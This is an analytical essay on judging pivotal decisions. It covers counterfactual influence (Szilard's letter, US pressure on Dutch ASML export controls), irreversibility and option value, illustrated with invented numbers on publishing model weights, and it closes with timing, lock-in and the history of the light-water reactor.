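To estimate what the letter changed, the analyst has to choose a specific outcome, in this case a working American atomic bomb by August 1945. Frisch and Peierls did their calculation without help from Roosevelt's committee. Bush created his organisation to prepare American science for war, not because of uranium, and Britain and the United States began exchanging military secrets in September 1940. The British findings would therefore probably have reached Bush at about the same time without the letter. Fermi had also briefed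 the US Navy on fission in March 1939, so Szilard's group was not the only possible source of an early warning.

The letter's most plausible remaining influence on the outcome is through the experiments at Columbia, which led to Fermi's first reactor in December 1942. Reactors produced the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but the Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium, which could be made without a reactor. So the letter probably made little difference to whether the United States had at least one bomb by August 1945. It may have made more difference to how many bombs the country could build soon afterwards, because plutonium was quicker to produce in quantity.

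The letter may even have caused some delay. Because an official committee existed, people outside it could reasonably assume that it was handling the question, while its chairman kept the most important evidence to himself. Nobody can measure this effect, but an analyst who assumed that every step brought a bomb closer would miss it.

Oliphant looks like a stronger candidate for second-order influence because he found where communication was blocked and worked around it. His effect was probably limited too, since Bush and Conant officially received the MAUD report in early October. He may have gained only weeks, though that could still matter in wartime.

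Szilard was still right to try. In the summer of 1939 he could not have known what Frisch and Peierls would calculate the following spring, and asking for a signature took little effort. An adviser has to estimate an action's influence without knowing what a historian will know afterwards, so an action can be worth taking even if it turns out to have changed little.

### American pressure on Dutch export controls

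The Dutch case started with the blocked sale of 2019 and is still under way. There is good evidence that American pressure mattered at the start, because the Dutch government granted a licence for the machine in 2018 and then let it lapse. In 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Mint's *US-China tech war* quotes ASML's executives in January 2024 saying they did not expect licences to ship their most advanced immersion systems, the best deep ultraviolet machines, to China that year.

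Besides pressing the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports, the United States restricted some of them directly. In October 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over some slightly older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that they contained American parts. The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for those machines in September 2024, and ASML called the change technical and expected no effect on its finances. Since American rules already covered the sales that mattered, the Dutch decision mainly changed which government issued the licence. An analyst who recorded it as another success for American pressure on the Dutch government would count the same restriction twice.

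The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress on 2 April 2026, would combine the two routes. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would give allied governments 150 days after enactment to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American national security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment. The restrictions would cover new sales as well as repairs and software updates for machines at designated Chinese factories.

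The US government would therefore be a second-order actor while it waited for the Dutch government to decide, and would become a first-order actor if it acted without waiting. An actor can have either role on the same question, depending on which of its powers it uses.

US officials have also approached ASML directly. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an extreme ultraviolet machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it. Pressure on the company and on its government targets the same shipments, so the effects cannot be added together either.

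Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress passes the bill. There is a 40% chance that the Dutch match the American restrictions, and if they don't, a 70% chance that Washington imposes them alone. The chance of a servicing ban is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, or 82%. Adding 40% and 70% would give an impossible 110%, because the 70% applies only if the Dutch don't match the restrictions. If the chance of a ban would have been 10% without the bill, the bill raises it by 72 percentage points. A lobbyist who changes the bill's chance of passing by 5 points therefore changes the chance of a ban by 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 points.

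The Netherlands is also trying to influence Washington, so the network has a loop. By June 2026, Dutch ministers were making their second visit to Washington in a short time over the bill (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November, the government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on making sure the bill did not pass.

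The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it became law, he said, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026) relays these remarks from Reuters in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the bill.

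This resistance suggests that Washington's influence in 2019 is a poor guide to its influence now. The entries in W change with governments, with how much a request would hurt the country being asked, and with how often that country has already given way. The Dutch accepted controls on the sale of some machines, but a servicing ban would affect equipment that Chinese customers have already paid for. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) quotes ASML's estimate that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14–15%.

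Congress will make the next decision. The sponsors want to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, and a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, told Zhang on 25 November that they expected it to be included. If they succeed, the important decision after that would be the Commerce Department's judgement on whether diplomacy had failed. The Dutch plan to influence that judgement by asking Washington not to enforce the law.

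The results of a ban would depend on second-order effects like those of the 2019 decision. Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 now seem to be in use. Engineers use them to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips by exposing each silicon wafer several times, which costs more and produces more defective chips than using the extreme ultraviolet machines they could not buy. The 2019 decision probably slowed Chinese chipmaking without stopping it.

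IO+ reports that output at Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Critics reply that Chinese firms could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since China provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 by Zhang's figure and a third by IO+'s, but he could still be right. Over two years, a servicing ban would probably reduce the number of advanced chips China could make, but over ten it could increase that number if it gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they now lack. American influence over the Dutch decision would then be just as large, but it would work against the outcome Washington wants.

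## Testing whether a decision can be undone

If a ban on servicing ASML's machines sent customers to Chinese toolmakers, Washington could lift the ban within weeks, but the toolmakers would keep the customers and the experience. Difficulty of reversal belongs in the test for a pivotal decision because some mistakes cannot be corrected, and a simple calculation shows how much more harm those mistakes do.

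Suppose two decisions each have a 20% chance of being a mistake that does 30 units of harm. If nobody can correct the mistake, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6. If someone can correct it after a tenth of the harm has occurred, the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Advice that prevented the mistake would therefore be worth ten times as much when nobody can correct it.

### Cost, time and chance

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, and that it is useful to ask what restoring the earlier state would cost. Even a lost forest can grow back, given enough money and time. But cost alone is not enough to judge reversibility, because a cheap remedy can fail or arrive too late. An analyst also needs to estimate how long undoing the decision would take and how likely it is to work.

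Reversing a decision quickly often costs more than reversing it slowly, so an estimate of only the cost or only the time is little help in judging how reversible the decision is. Suppose the transport ministry chose the wrong charging plug, half a million cars already have the matching socket, and a new socket costs €600. Converting every car within a year would cost €300 million. Requiring the new socket only in new cars would cost very little, but the conversion would take about fifteen years.

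The chance of reversing a decision often depends on who has to agree. If changing the standard requires the consent of three bodies, and each has an independent 70% chance of consenting, the chance that all three will is only 34%. Some of them may also have come to like the existing standard since the ministry adopted it.

The three estimates combine into the expected loss from a mistake:

L = p(C + ht) + (1 − p)H

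Here p is the chance that undoing works, C is its cost, t is the number of years it takes, h is the harm done in each of those years, and H is the total harm if nobody ever undoes the decision. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If the wrong plug costs drivers €40 million a year for fifteen years, H is €600 million. With a one-year conversion and a 34% chance of agreement, the expected loss is about €510 million. Halving the price of a socket would reduce it to about €460 million, and raising the chance of agreement to 90% would reduce it to about €370 million. In this case the ministry would gain more by settling in advance how it could change the standard than by making the sockets cheaper.

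### What stands in the way

Irreversibility can be physical, informational, institutional or strategic, depending on what prevents people from restoring the earlier state.

Nuclear waste is an example of physical irreversibility. An operator can shut down a reactor in a day, but the waste it has already produced remains dangerous. A federal appeals court ruling, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, quotes the Supreme Court's observation that many of the substances in this waste need isolation for between 600 and hundreds of thousands of years. More money can pay for better storage, but it does little to shorten the time the waste must be isolated.

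Informational irreversibility arises because people can copy information at almost no cost. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, which cost little, but copies continued to circulate. The chance of recovering every copy was close to zero, however much Meta spent. The harm still decreased over time, because better models soon made the leaked ones less important.

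A decision is institutionally irreversible when the law allows a reversal but the organisations needed to carry it out no longer exist in the same form. Germany shut its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023. Parliament could repeal the closure law fairly quickly, but the operators have begun dismantling the stations and have said they do not want to restart them. Restarting would also require new licences, and specialist staff have left.

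A decision is strategically irreversible when undoing it would not undo other people's responses to it. In 1970 the United States began deploying land-based missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads, and the Soviet Union deployed its own within about five years. By 2014 the United States had reversed its decision by reducing its land-based missiles to one warhead each, but Russia still has missiles that carry several.

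One decision can face several of these barriers. Publishing a model's weights is informationally irreversible, and may also be strategically irreversible if rivals respond by publishing theirs. A reversal has to overcome every barrier, so its chance of success is no higher than the chance of overcoming the hardest one.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should affect a decision when more information is expected. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. A preserved forest can still be logged later, but clear-cutting can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible choice should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

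In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry examined a similar problem in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher, quoted by Sunstein, says it arises when the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) emphasises a further condition, that the decision-maker is able to delay.

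Developer A's decision about publishing its model's weights meets these conditions. The earlier calculations considered only harm, but publication also has benefits. Suppose publishing is worth +10 to society if the model is safe and −30 if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 0.2. The expected value of publishing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Never publishing is worth 0, so an analyst who considered only these two choices would recommend publication.

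Now suppose the firm can first run a test that costs 1 and always detects an unsafe model. It would publish the model if it passed and withhold it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Waiting for the test is better than publishing at once as long as the test costs less than 6. This fits a rule from the economist Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), which says to make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

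The advantage of waiting disappears if the firm can easily recall the weights. Suppose the firm would discover the danger once people were using the model, and a recall would limit the total loss to 3. Publishing now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, more than waiting is worth. According to *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, uncertainty has no effect on the timing of a fully reversible investment. Similarly, if recall were free and immediate, the firm would have no reason to test first.

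Recall has to be very reliable, though. If it worked only nine times out of ten, publishing now would be worth 6.9, slightly less than waiting. It also has to be fast, because waiting becomes the better choice once the loss before a successful recall exceeds 5. If the loss starts at 3 and grows by 1 each month, the firm has two months to complete the recall.

| | Publish now | Wait for the test |
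|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights, and the test is perfect | 2 | 7 |
| Recall limits the loss to 3 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Recall limits the loss to 3, but works nine times in ten | 6.9 | 7 |
| The test catches half of unsafe models | 2 | 4 |
| A rival publishes during the wait with probability 0.7 | 2 | 2.8 |
| The test catches half, and the rival may publish | 2 | 1.9 |

Real tests miss some unsafe models. If the test catches a share s of them and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 1 + 6s. This is more than 2, and waiting is worthwhile, only if the test catches more than one unsafe model in six. The threshold is low because an unsafe model does so much harm. False alarms raise it, and a test that also rejects one safe model in ten has to catch at least 30% of the unsafe ones.

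The value of waiting also depends on whether the firm is replaceable. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that a rival with a similar model, equally likely to be unsafe, publishes without testing while Developer A waits. If the rival publishes, society faces the same gamble as if Developer A had published immediately, worth 2, but Developer A has spent 1 on the test. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for publishing now. Publishing now is better only if the rival's probability of publishing exceeds 5/6.

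The last row of the table combines a test that catches half of unsafe models with a 0.7 chance that the rival publishes. Waiting would still be the better choice with either problem alone, but with both it is worth 1.9, slightly less than publishing now. If the rival's chance of publishing stays at 0.7, waiting is better only when the test catches more than five in nine unsafe models. An adviser who wants the firm to wait should therefore ask about the quality of the test and the competition together.

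### Objections to the argument

#### Every act is irreversible

Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on its description. Every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never recover those hours.

Sunstein replies that environmentalists who worry about irreversibility mean large, lasting changes for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't justify special precautions. An analyst can avoid most of the difficulty by first naming the outcome to be restored. The ministry can't change the fact that it chose the plug, but it may be able to give drivers in 2040 the convenience they would have had with a better one.

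#### Waiting can be irreversible too

Delay also causes permanent losses. If a useful model would have helped doctors diagnose patients this year, publishing it next year does not help those who died in the meantime. In the weights case, waiting would still be better than publishing at once as long as it destroyed less than about 62% of the benefit of a safe model. That threshold is high because the possible harm is three times the possible gain. If the possible harm were smaller, a modest delay could be worse than publishing at once.

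A delay may also harm different people from those it protects. Sunstein points out that some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but poor countries are likely to benefit from it most. A rich country that insisted on waiting could make itself safer while poor countries bore most of the harm from the delay.

Climate policy shows how hard it can be to decide which course keeps options open. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so emitting them is practically irreversible. The American judge Richard Posner therefore argued that cutting emissions now keeps open the option to stop or slow warming later at lower cost. But a government that replaces its power stations cannot recover the money it spent if warming turns out to be mild. Fisher wrote that, in the abstract, it is unclear whether these conditions favour investing sooner or later. Sunstein accepted that both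 courses carry irreversible losses, but judged the losses from warming large enough to justify investing in emission cuts.

Waiting can therefore preserve options or reduce them. Developer A keeps its choice open by waiting because the weights stay private, whereas waiting on climate policy means continuing to emit, which leaves fewer options. An analyst should ask which course leaves more alternatives open at a future date, regardless of which one looks like inaction.

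#### Learning can justify committing more

The original results on option value apply to all-or-nothing decisions, or to benefits that rise linearly with the size of the commitment. When people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning more can favour either a smaller or a larger early commitment. Larry Epstein (1980) found a condition that determines which. Let x be the size of the early commitment, π the current estimate of the chance that the bad case is true, and V(x, π) the best result still available after the commitment. The prospect of better information favours a smaller commitment now if the extra value of committing more, ∂V/∂x, is concave in π (its graph bends downwards), and a larger one if it is convex. If it is neither, there is no general answer.

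The weights case meets the condition for caution. If Developer A has already published, the expected result is 10 − 40π. If it has not, it can still choose between that and 0. Having already published makes no difference while π is below 0.25, but above that it lowers the expected result by a steadily growing amount, so a graph of its effect against π bends downwards. With π at 0.2 and no test, the firm loses nothing by publishing early. With a perfect test, π becomes either 0 or 1, and publishing early loses 30 one time in five, an average loss of 6.

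The opposite can happen with emissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country must keep its total emissions over two decades within a limit of either 4 or 12 billion tonnes, with equal chances, and that each doubling of a decade's emissions brings it the same benefit. If it won't learn the limit in time, it has to assume 4 and will emit 2 billion tonnes in each decade. If it will learn the limit after the first decade, its best plan is to emit about 2.5 billion at first and then either 1.5 or 9.5 billion. The prospect of learning increases the country's irreversible emissions in the first decade, because on average it will have more room in the second and it can still cut sharply if the limit turns out to be 4.

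This possibility mattered in the climate debate. Alistair and David Ulph (1997) argued that the earlier results did not apply even to a simple model of global warming, and that for important parameter values the prospect of better information justified smaller immediate emission cuts. Their argument shows only that future research is not, in itself, a reason for larger cuts. The expected damage from warming could still justify large ones.

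*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. An analyst can therefore check whether a commitment would make coming information more or less valuable. In the weights case, the test result is worth 6 to a firm that has not yet published and nothing to one that has. In the emissions case, knowing the limit is worth more to a country that has already used most of its allowance. Waiting for information usually has some value when committing first would make that information useless.

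#### Some choices should be permanent

Giving up flexibility is sometimes useful. Sunstein calls this benefit "precommitment value", and his examples include constitutions and a promise to retaliate that deters an attack. Similarly, Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishments so that a country considering a violation would know it could not block the penalty later.

Permanence has a similar advantage when a developer publishes model weights. A hospital may build a diagnostic tool on a published model because the developer cannot withdraw it. If the developer could recall the weights, cautious users might stay away. In the invented case, if their caution reduced the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 9, publishing with a right of recall would be worth 6.6, less than the 7 from testing first and then publishing permanently.

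Making a decision permanent can also make a mistake harder to correct, and Sunstein warns that any precommitment can create problems. The usual compromise is to learn first and commit later. This works badly when the decision-makers may soon lose office, because they have to weigh what they could learn by waiting against the chance that their successors will decide differently.

### Irreversibility as a legal test

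Since 1970, the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA) has required U.S. federal agencies to publish a detailed statement about any major action they plan that would significantly affect the environment. Among other things, the statement must identify "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve.

Until 2023 the clause covered commitments of any resources, according to the statute's notes on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site. Mondaq's *NEPA amendments aim to streamline environmental review* reports that the amendments largely wrote existing practice into law, but that agencies now have to identify only commitments of federal resources. This matters for technology because when an agency licenses a private plant, much of the money and material isn't federal.

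NEPA governs what agencies study but not what they decide, so an agency can accurately describe an irreversible loss and then go ahead. The Act normally limits the study to two years. When an agency is deciding how thorough a review an action needs, it does not have to do new research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. This rule resembles the comparison of a test's value with its price in the weights case.

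The best-known application to a new technology is *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Commission was developing the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. It expected to spend over $2 billion on the programme, and predicted that by 2000 breeder reactors would have as much generating capacity as all the country's power stations had in the early 1970s. It accepted that it had to write environmental statements for individual plants, but argued that a statement on the whole programme would be premature and require a "crystal ball".

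The court ordered the Commission to write an environmental impact statement. It reasoned that once technologies become commercially feasible, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". The choice of research to fund therefore largely determines which technologies will be available decades later. According to the opinion in the Federal Reporter, the Commission admitted that its spending on this reactor had slowed the development of alternatives, including other kinds of breeder. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) described the ruling as shifting attention from separate projects to the earliest stages of policy.

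Later events only partly support the court's reasoning. Congress cancelled the demonstration plant in 1983, and in 2000 the United States had no commercial breeder reactors. The money could not be recovered, but spending it did not force anyone to use the technology. A large sum already spent does not by itself make a project hard to stop, which depends on what remains to be paid and who wants to continue.

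Past spending can favour completing a project even when nobody reasons badly. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, and the builders learn after spending 90 that it will be worth only 50. The plant should never have been started, but finishing it now costs 10 and brings a benefit of 50. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, applied a psychological version of this argument to NEPA in 1989, in a remark Sunstein quotes about an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". Because a study that arrives when the building is nearly finished is unlikely to change the decision, Breyer thought that judges should consider this risk when asked to halt a project temporarily.

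Some appeals courts used to presume that any environmental harm was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected this presumption in the 1980s and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. One reason to weigh both is that halting a project can also cause permanent damage. Sunstein describes a dispute over a logging road, where stopping its use would have left diseased trees in place and let the infection spread through the forest.

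The best-known reference to irreversibility in international law is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The threshold is low because the damage can be either serious or irreversible. But the principle only rules out one reason for inaction, and does not specify how much to spend or what to do when the measure itself has irreversible effects. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, called weak versions of precaution like this one sensible.

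Sunstein has proposed a more demanding version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he described it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. He interprets NEPA this way, treating the cost of a study or a court-ordered delay as the premium. He admits that he has no formula for setting the premium. As in the weights case, it depends on the size of the possible harm, the quality of the information, and the cost of delay.

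He also thinks option value misses part of what people mean by irreversible. People object to a species dying out partly because nothing else is like it, and no payment would be a real substitute. He does not claim such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against money all the time. This second idea gives no rule for choosing, but it affects how an analyst should measure the cost of undoing a decision. Compensating the families of people killed by a faulty medical device does not undo the harm, so an estimate of C should not count compensation as a repair.

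## Judging when a decision is still open

Timing needs its own test, because a decision can greatly affect the outcome and be impossible to undo, yet still not be worth an adviser's time. Somebody may have made it already, or nobody may yet know enough to give useful advice about it. For example, an expert who reaches the transport minister a month after the ministry has signed its charger contracts is too late to influence that decision. Maas calls the right period a critical moment, but his definition does not explain how to recognise one in advance.

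### Early ignorance and late control

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily control a new technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Carmakers designed higher-compression engines that needed leaded fuel, and refineries planned their output around it. The United States began removing the lead in the 1970s and finished in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

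The Collingridge dilemma describes a trade-off that an analyst can estimate. Suppose the ministry can choose between two charging plugs now or in any of the next three years. Each year it learns more about which plug is better, but carmakers may settle on one before it acts. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they chose the better plug.

| When the ministry decides | Chance that it would pick the better plug | Chance that the choice is still open | Chance that the country gets the better plug |
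|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| After one year | 70% | 90% | 68% |
| After two years | 85% | 60% | 71% |
| After three years | 95% | 20% | 59% |

With these invented numbers, the best time to decide is after two years, when the ministry still has much to learn and has a 40% chance of being too late. Collingridge advised making mistakes easier to correct instead of trying to forecast better. The ministry could require every charger to accept an adapter. If that kept the chance of the choice still being open at 80% in the third year, waiting until then would give the country an 86% chance of getting the better plug.

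The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made".

Winner's own examples suggest this is too strong. He distinguished the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design, which can matter just as much. The University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Adding electronic sorters to the machine then changed the balance of wealth and power again. Winner also described how disabled people in the 1970s forced Americans to redesign buses,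 buildings and pavements that had shut them out for decades. An analyst who finds that the adoption decision is closed should therefore check which design decisions are still open.

Early choices can also concern how officials understand a technology. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites Winner's passage as a reason to study six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. The transcripts show who spoke while opinions were forming, but not what the senators would have done after hearing other people.

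### How a choice closes

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how increasing returns can lock in a technology in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Manufacturers learn to build it more cheaply, repair shops learn to fix it, and other firms make products that work with it. People may also choose it because they expect everyone else to.

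Suppose the ministry sets no standard, and car fleets choose between plug A and plug B one after another. Half prefer A and half prefer B, in random order, and each values its preferred plug at €1,000 more per car than the other. The leading plug also gains €100 in value per car for each fleet it is ahead by, because it has more chargers.

At first every fleet buys the plug it prefers, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. If A gets ten fleets ahead, its extra chargers are worth €1,000 per car, which cancels out the preference for B. Assuming that fleets follow the majority when the two plugs are equally attractive, every fleet from then on buys A, each purchase widens the lead, and the market is locked in.

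The calculation shows that, starting from no lead, one plug locks in after an average of 100 purchases. If A leads by k fleets, its chance of winning is (10 + k)/20, or 65% with a lead of three and 90% with a lead of eight. An adviser who arranges one additional purchase of A raises that chance by 5 percentage points at any time before lock-in, but has no effect on it afterwards. The cost of reversing the result keeps growing as the lead grows. When A is 50 fleets ahead, the ministry would have to pay even a fleet that prefers B €4,000 per car to buy it.

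An early lead doesn't always end this way. If the benefit of extra chargers stopped growing at €500 per car, it would never outweigh anyone's preference, and both plugs would survive. Before predicting that a market will lock in, an analyst should ask how large the benefits of joining the majority could become.

### The light-water reactor

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs were available in the 1950s. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and Canada developed one that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

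Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used the theory of increasing returns to explain why light water reactors became dominant even though specialists considered them inferior to other designs. He attributed their success largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and spent heavily on developing them.

The navy wanted a compact engine for submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, backed pressurised-water reactors, and the *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in another submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after leaks.

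In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked Rickover to adapt the navy's design for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began producing electricity in December 1957. Di Nucci's history, *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, attributes the early success of light water to this link with military research and to close integration between industry and government.

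Manufacturers and electricity companies finished the process. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a light-water plant from General Electric at a fixed price. General Electric and its competitor Westinghouse lost heavily on 14 such contracts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The low prices, together with optimistic assumptions about economies of scale, led many other utilities to underestimate costs and order plants without a fixed price. (The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Journal maintains that larger light-water reactors did cost less per megawatt, so the utilities may have been right about the direction of the effect and wrong about its size.)

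American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. The Department of Energy found that utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today before reliable figures were available for the cost of building and running the earliest commercial ones. This closely fits Collingridge's dilemma, since the information arrived when the decision was no longer open.

The choice of reactor closed at different times in different countries. France abandoned its gas-graphite design in 1969. Britain chose an improved gas-cooled reactor in 1965 and turned to pressurised water only in the 1980s, for a single plant. Canada kept its heavy-water design. An analyst who asked in 1968 whether the choice was still open would have had to specify the country.

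With hindsight, the navy's decision was probably the first pivotal one for civilian power, although nobody involved was choosing a reactor for power stations. It may have been hard to change, because the *Seawolf*'s problems suggest that another officer would also have ended up with water cooling. The 1953 decision to adapt a naval design for the first large civilian plant seems to have been easier to change. It was also a public decision about electricity, so an outside expert would have had a better chance of noticing it.

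### What critics of lock-in stories answer

Economists disagree about whether markets get stuck with worse technologies. The best-known disputed example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in 1985 as a layout that survived although a faster one existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence that the other layout was faster was weak. Their paper *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013) restates the case against David and Arthur, whose ideas had by then appeared in antitrust actions, most famously the one against Microsoft.

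Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that accounts of lock-in often combine. First, an early event may affect which option wins without making anyone worse off. Second, the winner may turn out to be worse than a rival, though nobody could have known this at the time. Third, people may have had the knowledge and means to get a better result but failed to do so. They count only the third as a real inefficiency. In an encyclopaedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about lock-in outside those markets.

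The economics blog post *Path dependence*, on Offsetting Behaviour (2011), applies their questions to the reactor, starting with whether light water was the worse choice. This is hard to settle. Rival designs also had serious problems. A sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, and Dungeness B, a British gas-cooled station begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. But light water had far more money and operating experience behind it, so its early lead may partly explain its rivals' problems. The critics' strongest finding doesn't cover this case, because governments made the decisive early choices.

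An analyst can call the choice of reactor pivotal without settling this argument, because two designs that cost the same could still have very different effects on the spread of nuclear weapons. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, while Canada's heavy-water design can use natural uranium. The choice therefore affected how many countries wanted access to enrichment, which can also produce material for bombs.

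### Critical junctures and the signs of an open choice

Political scientists use the more general term "critical juncture" for periods like these. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), by Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, defines one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. "Relatively short" means short compared with how long the effects last. Most American utilities committed themselves to light-water reactors in about four years, and the consequences have lasted for about sixty years.

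Their definition depends on the range of choice and does not require anything to change. A government may come close to replacing an institution and then keep it. For example, OpenAI could have lost most of its staff after dismissing Sam Altman, but it reinstated him as chief executive. An analyst who lists only the moments when something changed will miss such cases and overestimate how often open choices lead to change.

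Dramatic events can also occur when the range of choice is narrow. The negotiations over the Baruch Plan attracted wide attention, but if their failure was overdetermined, as Zaidi and Dafoe judge, they were not a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend checking such judgements with counterfactuals limited to options that people at the time considered and could have adopted.

These definitions suggest that a choice may be opening when an existing contract, licence or treaty nears expiry, when the responsible office commissions papers on more than one option, or when the groups that defended the old arrangement begin to disagree. A change of minister also matters if the previous minister was the obstacle. Documents and interviews can confirm all of these signs, whereas heavy press coverage shows only that people are talking about the subject.

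Signs of a closing choice are easier to count.

| Sign that a choice is closing | What to measure | The light-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers commit before the evidence arrives | Share of orders that buyers place before anyone has operating data | Utilities ordered most American plants before they had real cost figures |
| Other institutions adapt to one option | Rules, factories and training courses that suit only that option | In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria written for water-cooled plants |
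| Rivals lose their sponsors | Budgets cut and research teams disbanded | France gave up gas-graphite in 1969 |
| Switching gets more expensive | Payment that a new buyer would need to choose the alternative | Rival designs had to compete with years of naval spending |

The rate of change matters more than the current level. If the payment needed to attract a new buyer to the alternative has doubled in a year, the decision is closing even if the alternative still has half the market.

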